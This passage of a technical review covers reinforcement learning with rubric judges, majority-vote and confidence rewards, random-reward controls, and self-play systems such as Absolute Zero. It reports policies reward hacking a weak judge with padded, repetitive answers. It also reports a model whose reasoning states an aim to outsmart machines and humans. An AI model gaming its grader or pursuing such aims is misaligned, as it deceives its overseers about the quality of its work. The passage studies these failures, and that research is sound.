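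The evidence that quality fell also comes from language models. The panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but that doesn't validate its overall preferences. A blind comparison by physicians would be more convincing.

A second experiment from Scale AI found a similar decline with different models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers every 20 steps. On difficult questions from HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini's grades climbed to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, Claude's grades fell by about 22 points from their peak. By then the policy had begun to fill its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer to a science question reached the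 maximum length.

Claude may be too strict, but a constant difference in strictness would leave the two curves parallel. Instead, they moved in opposite directions, which is better evidence of reward hacking and matches the pattern Gao and colleagues found for ordinary reward models.

### Attempts to limit the damage

Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. Under the full rubric, an answer about the ankle with clear sentences and tidy headings but no useful advice scores 0.2. It scores 0 if a step omits the two criteria for style, and 2 out of 3, or 0.67, if a step omits those for doctors and swelling. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria in a given step, so the comparison within each GRPO group remains fair. Averaged over many steps, the method favours roughly the same answers as the full rubric does, but the reward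 varies more from step to step for a trick that satisfies only one or two criteria than for an answer that is better in many respects.

Omitting about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Omitting 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical result than the full rubric did.

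Several criteria may reward the same thing in different words. If two criteria both reward good organisation and each has a 50% chance of being omitted, both are omitted only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried omitting similar criteria together, which improved the results further. Another method, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ, did worse than no intervention, perhaps because it adds weight to the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

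Stopping early would have worked better than any of these in the science experiment. Without dropout, the policy's best score was 67.5%, about ten points above the late average with dropout. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the training reward keeps rising. Claude costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so it is affordable for occasional checks but not for scoring every answer.

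Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how probable the same policy finds those answers without it. As the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric, the difference between the answers' probabilities with and without it shrinks. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. With the weak judge, the training reward didn't indicate that peak. But the measure tracks how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect whether the rubric rewards the wrong things.

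That requires changing the criteria. Some developers add negative criteria that penalise known tricks, but this takes extra work and covers only the tricks they have noticed. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects in model-written rubrics before training begins, and presents it as a complement to methods such as dropout that act during training.

### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

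If models trained on mathematics and code also became better at advice and writing, developers would have less need for judges of any kind. Researchers disagree about how far this is happening. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published the same month, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

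Both can be right. If a model's score rose from 40 to 90 on checkable tasks and from 30 to 45 on open-ended ones, the model would have improved at both, and the gap would have grown from 10 points to 45. METR is also mainly concerned with tasks relevant to AI research, and training in mathematics and programming may help a model more with those tasks than with writing a short story.

Neither finding shows what caused the improvement. Developers train current models on human preferences, model judgements and rubrics as well as verifiable rewards, so progress on open-ended tasks could come from any of these. To measure transfer, a developer would have to train a model on verifiable rewards alone and have people compare its advice and writing before and after. The nearest published evidence is the second stage of R1's training, in which rule-based rewards alone had little effect on preference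 scores, though a stronger model might transfer more.

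## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A model that judges its own answers still works from written criteria, and developers have usually trained it on some human or model judgements. An intrinsic reward needs neither, because it comes only from the policy's own outputs or confidence. In 2025 several teams reported large gains in mathematics from intrinsic rewards. In later experiments, the gains often didn't last, and some models improved almost as much with random rewards.

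### The majority vote as an answer key

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on a test's questions without seeing the answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and a script extracts their final answers. The most common answer becomes the label. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, and GRPO trains the model on 32 of the 64.

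Suppose 30 of the 64 solutions to the prime-number question give the correct answer, 77, while 20 give 75 and the rest give other numbers. The 30 correct solutions earn the reward because 77 is the most common answer. If 75 had been the most common, the solutions giving 75 would have earned the reward instead.

The team trained each model separately on each benchmark. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct before and after training. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, most of them easier than those on the AIME.

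| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 89.6 → 90.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 40.8 → 51.0 |

After training, a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was on average more accurate than the majority vote of 64 answers from the original model. Imitating the original votes would not be expected to produce that result. Zuo and colleagues attribute it to repeating the vote during training, since a better model produces better labels. On MATH-500 the model did almost as well as a copy trained on the correct answers, and training on one maths benchmark also raised its scores on the others. Its score on GPQA Diamond, the science test, fell slightly.

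The method worked best on problems the model could already nearly solve. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gained 45.4 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels and 16.8 points on the hardest.

On AIME 2024, the majority answer, which served as the label, was right for only 37% of the problems at first, yet 92% of the rewards matched those a correct answer key would have given. The policy's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the label even when the label was also wrong, so they correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and consider it an important reason for the method's success.

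The 92% accuracy does not by itself show that the rewards were useful. Judging by its score before training, the policy was wrong about 87% of the time, so a verifier that gave every answer 0 would have been about 87% accurate and taught the policy nothing. Mostly correct rewards can also favour a wrong answer. Suppose two of ten solutions end in 75, one ends in the correct answer, 77, and the other seven end in seven different wrong numbers. Seven of the ten rewards are right, but GRPO gives the two solutions ending in 75 an advantage of +2 and all the others, including the correct one, −0.5.

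### Rewards for confidence

Other intrinsic rewards skip the vote and measure how confident the policy is in what it writes. One of them is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens:

reward = (1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where n is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the policy gave to the token it chose. Other versions use the probability of the whole answer, or reward the policy when it concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. None of these requires a final answer that a script can extract and count. The reward that Fu and colleagues analysed belongs to this family.

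The choice of formula affects how training goes wrong. In the example used for Fu and colleagues' theory, a 100-token answer in which each token had a probability of 90% had a total probability of about 1 in 38,000. A 10-token answer with a probability of only 80% per token had a total probability of about 1 in 9. Rewarding total probability therefore favours short answers, even when the policy is less sure of each token. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but repeated text is easy to predict, so a policy can raise its average by repeating itself.

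He et al. observed both failures when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, with five intrinsic rewards. Rewarding total probability made its answers too brief, and two rewards that averaged over tokens made it repetitive. Majority voting was among the rewards that kept working longest.

### How agreement grows

He and colleagues also worked out what majority voting does to a policy's answers. They assume that training maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the policy at the start of the step. If p is the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, the best possible policy under this objective gives it with probability

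p_new = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p / (1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and a starting probability of 40%, the odds are multiplied by 2.72, from 0.67 to 1.81, which raises the probability to 64%. A second step raises it to 83% and a third to 93%. As in Fu and colleagues' model, this happens whether or not the favoured answer is right.

These figures are upper limits for each step. In practice the policy gets one small update before the next vote, so the probability rises more slowly.

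He and colleagues present a proof that if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, the policy ends up giving that answer every time. They call this sharpening, and extend the analysis to confidence-based rewards. The assumptions are slightly too weak for the proof, since a probability can keep rising but level off at, say, 90%. In their experiments with small datasets, however, agreement did approach 100%.

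The theorem covers one problem at a time. In the TTRL runs, the votes themselves became more accurate, presumably because training on one problem also changes a model's answers to others. Direct evidence of this comes from He and colleagues, who trained a model on six problems, one at a time. Its most confident solutions to those problems were mostly wrong, but it still began to answer two other problems correctly.

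### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base twice on DAPO's 17,000 maths problems, rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority vote in one run and answers that were correct in the other. At first, the majority-vote model did as well as or better than the other on three sets of competition problems. Later, its accuracy fell even as its answers continued to agree with each other more often.

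For all five intrinsic rewards, the team varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of rollouts and penalty for drifting from the starting model. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable choices combined, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH problems, with a confidence-based reward. The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right in only two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether or not it was correct.

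Training on small datasets did not cause the collapse. Over 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but not with 512 or more. In three repetitions, the policy never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. Training on the 40 problems from a single contest was also stable and improved scores on a different contest. TTRL's AIME benchmark has only 30 problems, which may help explain why its results looked so good.

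Training can also collapse when the reward is external. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems and used a program to grade its answers. In one run, the share of problems it solved rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That run used a simpler algorithm than GRPO, but sharp declines also occurred in shorter runs with GRPO. So a collapse alone doesn't show that the reward was intrinsic or wrong. The side-by-side comparison with correct answers is better evidence.

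A reward based on majority voting can keep rising as the policy gets worse, whereas a reward from a grading program would fall, so a developer using majority voting needs some other sign of when to stop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, tested one that requires no answer key. They used R-Zero, a system that writes its own questions and uses majority votes as the answers. Over 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. After each round, the team fitted a small language model to the questions and answers, then measured how much harder it was to predict those of the next round. By round 3, the new questions and answers were no harder to predict, which suggested that the system was producing little that was new.

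He and colleagues found that, across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from training on correct answers. A short run with majority voting can therefore help a developer choose a base model. The researchers say that this measure needs no correct answers, but they define the collapse as the point where the accuracy of the rewards falls below 1%, and calculating that accuracy requires correct answers.

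### Why collapse appears with many problems

Sharpening explains why a policy becomes fixed on a wrong answer to one problem, but not why a policy may end up giving the same answer to every problem, or why this happens only with larger datasets. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on what the problems share.

In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, and the policy's preference on problem i is

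zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all of them, and λ measures how strongly the common part affects each problem. In a language model, v might be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. With N problems, each uᵢ receives only about 1/N of the training, whereas v receives a contribution from every problem.

While the policy is undecided on most problems, a small chance shift in the shared preference v changes the result of some votes, and those votes push v further in the same direction. With three samples per vote, this feedback operates while the policy's probabilities are between about 21% and 79%, and it fades outside that range. The outcome therefore depends on whether v takes over before the policy settles on an answer to each problem. With more problems, the policy takes longer to settle, so v has more time to do so.

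Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems, which in Ding's simulations is about

N = 2.6 / (λ² log(0.096 / F)), where F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p is the probability that the policy initially gives its preferred answer to a problem. If p is 62.2%, F is about 0.0576. With λ = 0.1, the critical number is then about 500, close to the 536 that Ding found by simulating that case. Doubling λ cuts it to about 125. The threshold that He and colleagues found was between 128 and 512 problems, but the similarity means little because Ding chose λ instead of measuring it in their model.

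Ding also trained a small neural network to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one version, the network's design cancelled any shift common to all problems, and none of its runs collapsed. Collapse returned when Ding added a common shift back, and became more frequent with a stronger shift. This is good evidence that a shared preference can cause collapse.

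The theory is less useful for prediction. Forecasts based on the network before training were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting a collapse. The proposed remedy, a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across problems, stopped the network from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers came to follow another pattern unrelated to the task. It is not yet known how well the explanation fits a full-sized language model with thousands of possible answers.

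### Random rewards as a control

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested in *Spurious Rewards* how much of the improvement in such experiments depends on the reward being correct. They used GRPO with five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
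| A wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which solutions are correct, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Majority-vote rewards gained only 5.7 points more than random rewards. Researchers usually compare label-free methods with the untrained model, and in that comparison the full 27.1-point gain would appear to come from the votes.

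Researchers who claim that a model improved by learning from its own votes or confidence should therefore also train it with random rewards for comparison. They should test several model families, since incorrect and random rewards did little for most Llama and OLMo models and made some worse. They should also use newer test problems. On the 2025 AIME, held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

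Shao and colleagues also repeated TTRL on ten models. It worked well on the Qwen models but on few of the others. Zuo and colleagues, who cite this warning, reported gains for several Llama and Mistral models, though the gains were mostly smaller. The two teams used different set-ups, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

An experiment by He and colleagues raises the same question. They chose 32 problems on which the majority vote was almost always wrong and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on those votes. Its scores on contests from 2023 and 2024 still rose. They conclude that small datasets are safe even with wrong labels. But the model can hardly have learned the right answers from such labels, and training it with random rewards on the same 32 problems would show whether the votes contributed to the improvement.

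### Why random rewards can help

Shao and colleagues' own explanation is that training strengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's useful habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its solutions contained code. Telling the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, while the same instruction lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 36.8% to 15.2%.

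More code can account for only part of the gain. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, the increase in code would have raised the overall score to about 59%, a gain of about 10 points rather than 21.4. The researchers mention that training may also discourage repetition.

They attribute the direction of the change to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 10% reaches it at 12%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, since that would take 108%. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones. Random rewards otherwise push equally in both directions, so this small bias can strengthen what the model already tends to do. Without clipping, the results varied by chance from run to run.

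Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on problems from the MATH-500 test. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Neither model could do this for any problem in a benchmark released after the Qwen model. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems, and random rewards made training unstable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

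This also casts some doubt on TTRL's best-known result, the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of those problems word for word, but none from AIME 2025.

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and OLMo-2, a model whose developers published versions from many stages of its training. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. With versions from the final stage of training, which used more carefully chosen text, some runs with random rewards produced enormous improvements.

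In one experiment, a version that began at 13.5% reached 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A developer would need an answer key to identify the best run, and without one should expect a result closer to the average. The starting model also matters. When an earlier version was trained on the same solutions and random rewards, its average gain was 0.6 points.

Another explanation is that random rewards harm stronger models less, because they produce fewer wrong solutions that could be rewarded by luck. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites evidence that the clipping bias is too small for a model to learn anything from it and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly affects how varied a model's outputs are. The review considers the question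 open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models. Several of these causes could also be acting at once.

### Adding information from outside the policy

Some attempts to prevent collapse apply stricter rules to the majority vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a method that accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong and uses negative labels to rule out some of the other answers. This should help when the vote is close, but the method would still accept a wrong answer if the policy gave it consistently enough. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers had no formal account of when such votes are reliable.

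Correcting a confident mistake requires information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking candidate answers with a tool, so a popular wrong answer can lose to a less common one that passes the check.

The reward can also come from a second model. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward a policy for writing text to which a model from another developer assigns high probability. This method doesn't depend on counting final answers, so it also works for open-ended questions. They trained several small models this way, and two AI judges preferred the trained version to the original in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons. The best result was for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which won only 58.0% of comparisons with the original when it was trained on its own confidence instead.

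As a control much like random rewards, Gorbett and Shirazi replaced the second model with an untrained network, and Qwen2.5-0.5B still won 55.8% of the time. With trained models as the second model, it won between 59.2% and 70.0%, so most of the best result seems to depend on what the second model has learned. That model had been tuned to follow instructions, and any human judgements behind its tuning would indirectly shape the reward. A policy might also become less accurate as it learns to imitate the second model's style. The researchers saw no sign of this, but they did not test long training runs.

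He and colleagues tested their argument for outside checks using Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5. An expression like this is easier to check than to find. They had the model check its own expressions and used its judgments as the reward.

Two small Qwen3 models improved much more with this reward than with one based on confidence. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the policy kept getting better at the puzzle. The base model needed the right wording of the checking instructions, while an instruction-tuned version worked with both wordings the team tried. Its score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

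The result supports the idea that a model can be better at checking than at solving, but the evidence is early and comes from one kind of puzzle. The check was also not fully independent of the policy, since the same model wrote the expressions and judged them. For Countdown, a short program could have checked the expressions without error.

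## Absolute Zero, a model that sets its own programming tasks

A program can check a Countdown solution without error, but someone still has to supply the puzzles. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model supply its own problems. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, writes small Python programs, turns them into problems and learns by solving them. A Python interpreter runs the code to determine the right answers, whereas R-Zero relies on majority votes.

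### One program, three tasks

Every problem starts from a program, an input and the output that the program returns. In its role as proposer, the model writes the program and the input. Suppose it writes this program, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4 as the input:

```
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)
```

The interpreter runs it and returns 6. The same model, now in the role of solver, has to work out whichever part is missing:

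- Predict the output (deduction). The solver sees the program and the list, and must answer 6.
- Find an input (abduction). The solver sees the program and the output 6. The original list is a right answer, but so is a list containing only the number 6. The interpreter runs the program on the solver's input and checks that it returns 6.
- Infer the program (induction). For this type, the proposer takes an existing program and writes several inputs and a short description. The solver sees the description and half of the input-output pairs, perhaps that 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 6 and that 5, 7 gives 0. Its program must also be right on the hidden pairs, so one that returns 6 for the first list and 0 for everything else would fail if a hidden list were 8, 1.

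A problem enters training only if its program runs without an error, uses no software packages from a list of risky ones, and returns the same output when run twice.

The expected outputs in APPS were sometimes wrong because they disagreed with what the problem asked for. That can't happen in the first two task types, because the program doesn't have to meet any specification. Even if it had been meant to add up the odd numbers, 6 would still be the correct output. The interpreter's answers therefore need no human check, but for the same reason they can't be used to teach the model what people want from a program. The third type is an exception because its descriptions can be misleading and nothing checks them.

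### Rewarding tasks of the right difficulty

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all or none succeed

If the solver attempts a task eight times, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 when two attempts are correct and 0.25 when six are. Both roles lose points for badly formatted responses.

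It might seem that the proposer should make its tasks almost impossible, but then all eight attempts would usually fail. If the solver has a probability p of succeeding on each of n attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

1 − p − (1 − p)^n

With eight attempts, the expected reward is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 26%. A task with a 5% success rate has an expected reward of only 0.29. The formula therefore favours tasks on which a group of attempts is likely to include both successes and failures, which DAPO has to search for in a fixed collection.

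The proposer's prompt also includes a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. The first task was a function that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

Task variety seems to matter more than the proposer's training. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the full system averaged 46.8% on coding and maths benchmarks. The average fell to 45.4% without training the proposer, to 43.8% when the proposer saw no earlier tasks, and to 43.3% when the solver only predicted outputs. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried a reward that was highest at a success rate of 50%, and validation accuracy was 2% lower.

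### Comparison with human-curated problems

Zhao and colleagues trained two main models, one from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and one from its programming variant, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder. They tested both on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks, none of which used the training format. The table gives average scores in percent for these models and some of the alternatives.

| Starting model | Training problems | Coding | Maths | Overall |
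|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (untrained) | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 curated maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None (untrained) | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12,000 curated coding problems | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

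The best Absolute Zero model beat every model trained on curated problems by at least 1.8 points overall, despite training on none. But the lead depends on the starting model. Among models that started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, the one trained on 57,000 maths problems did better than Absolute Zero. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.7% overall, almost the same as Absolute Zero achieved from that base. The 0.3-point lead in coding amounts to solving one or two more of the 164 problems in one of the three benchmarks.

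The improvement in mathematics is more interesting because the models had practised only on Python. Absolute Zero raised the two models' maths averages by 10.9 and 15.2 points, while training on curated coding problems raised them by an average of only 0.65. It is unclear how much of the gain came from solving the tasks correctly, because a related Qwen2.5 model gained more than 20 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, and the paper's main comparisons do not include a run with random rewards.

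Larger Coder models gained more. The 3-billion-parameter model improved by 5.7 points overall, the 7-billion model by 10.2 and the 14-billion model by 13.2. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points, compared with the 4.5 it gained from training on curated maths problems.

The Llama model also produced some worrying passages in its reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and report several similar passages. A strange sentence from a small model is weak evidence of a lasting goal, but the reward covered only format and correctness, so it did not discourage such reasoning. The researchers conclude that such a system still needs human oversight.

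### What "zero data" excludes

"Zero data" refers to the reinforcement learning stage, when the model received no problems, reference answers or example solutions from outside and nobody graded its work. Machines also produced most of AlphaProof's formal problems, but those began as translations of problems written by people.

Absolute Zero still relied heavily on human work. People wrote most of the text and code used to train the Qwen and Llama models, which is why the proposer could write a working program from the start. People also built the Python interpreter, chose the three task types, wrote the instructions for each role, and set the reward formula and the safety rules. The benchmarks used to measure the improvement also consist largely of problems and answers written by people.

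Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, object that such a system can't acquire knowledge beyond what the model already has and what the interpreter's rules imply. They compare it to a person whose only contact with the world is a Python interpreter. That person could master every detail of Python, but would never learn what the world's software projects contain.

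### New ability or easier access to old ability

A model that trains on problems it sets itself may only become more reliable at things it could already do. The usual test for this is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

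| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer. But with enough attempts, the base model can solve more of the problems than the trained model can, and training has added no abilities that the base model lacked.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. (Several of them also worked on Absolute Zero.) Models trained with verifiable rewards led when k was small, but their starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one science and maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

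Lucky guesses could explain some of this in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one solution used sound reasoning. The base model also gave the trained model's reasoning a fairly high probability. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

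Chae and colleagues ran the same test on Absolute Zero, with the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter Coder models. Again, training helped at small k and the base models did better at large k, but the difference at large k was not statistically significant. The result gives no sign that training added new ability, and it is too weak to show that the models lost any of the ability they had.

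They also prove that training of this kind can never produce a solution to which the base model gives zero probability. This rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability. A second version of the proof covers solutions that are very unlikely, and limits how much their total probability can grow in one step. These limits multiply across steps, so if each step allowed growth of 10%, 200 steps would allow growth by a factor of about 190 million.

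### Evidence that training can teach new skills

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the strongest counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none in 128 attempts at each (a pass@128 of 0%), but after reinforcement learning it solved the whole family.

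Ordinary training failed because every attempt earned a reward of 0. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed. This alone didn't work, since the share of complete solutions stayed below 0.01%. But when they switched to a reward for passing every test, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. This is hard to describe as making an existing skill more reliable. The skill was narrow, though, and in their wider experiments trained models did much better on harder or recombined problems than on ones that needed a different kind of solution.

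A falling pass@k score can also hide new successes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem the model solves one time in eight has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. More training on it can't raise that score, but can make the model's solutions less varied. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of maths problems, the last 15 raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began solving some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but stopped solving a larger number.

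Such changes are partly luck. A model with a success rate of 0.1% will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so a problem can look unsolvable one day and solvable the next. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. (Plain GRPO would have learned nothing from these groups, so the update presumably worked by making the wrong answers less likely.)

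Agents that use tools may have more room to learn new skills, because one step can depend on what the last one found. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained to search for information on 100 problems that required two searches in sequence, with 64 attempts at each. The trained model solved five problems that its base model could not, and lost one that the base model could solve. On 100 maths problems without tools, it gained three and lost three. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about one time in five, so this result is only suggestive. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect, with a trained search agent doing better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. But sixteen attempts is a small number for this test, since Yue and colleagues often saw base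 models catch up only with more.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a negative result. A team's base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, and its trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The team cancelled a longer training run as a result. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that a longer training recipe called ProRL extended what models could solve on some tasks and levelled off on others.

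Two other findings suggest that the choice of training problems determines the outcome. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on these pairs, its accuracy on chains of three problems rose from 40.3% to 69.4%. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain steps together, but only if the model had first seen some examples of chaining.

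Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model new skills if something helps the model reach them, such as partial credit or easier versions of the problem. Absolute Zero's proposer might provide this help, since its reward favours tasks that the solver can only just solve, but the system's pass@k results so far give no evidence that it has.

### Agents that break and repair real software

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, applied the idea to whole software projects to give the model more to learn from. Their agent receives a project in a container and must work out how to run the project's tests. It then creates a bug and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. In a second role, the same model must repair the code, with the missing tests as its only description of the task.

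In the earlier calendar program, the agent might delete the rule that century years are usually not leap years, along with the test that 1900 has 365 days. The repairing agent gets the broken program and the deleted test. Automatic checks confirm that the original code passes, that the bug makes some tests fail, and that every changed file contributes to the failure. If a repair fails, the program it leaves behind can become a new, more complicated bug.

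The starting model had 32 billion parameters and had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Over 150 training steps, it gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a model trained in the same containers on human bug descriptions and tests, even though the benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language and its self-generated training tasks had included no such descriptions. This is the best evidence so far that tasks a model sets itself can replace curated ones in realistic work.

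The agent still relied on human work. Programmers wrote the projects and the tests that it weakened, and someone had prepared each container. Human instructions mattered too. When the researchers asked only for bugs, the agent made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It learned most when they told it to remove large pieces of code or to undo changes from the project's history. Rewarding it for bugs of the right difficulty, however, was hardly better than rewarding it for any valid bug.

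### What stops the improvement

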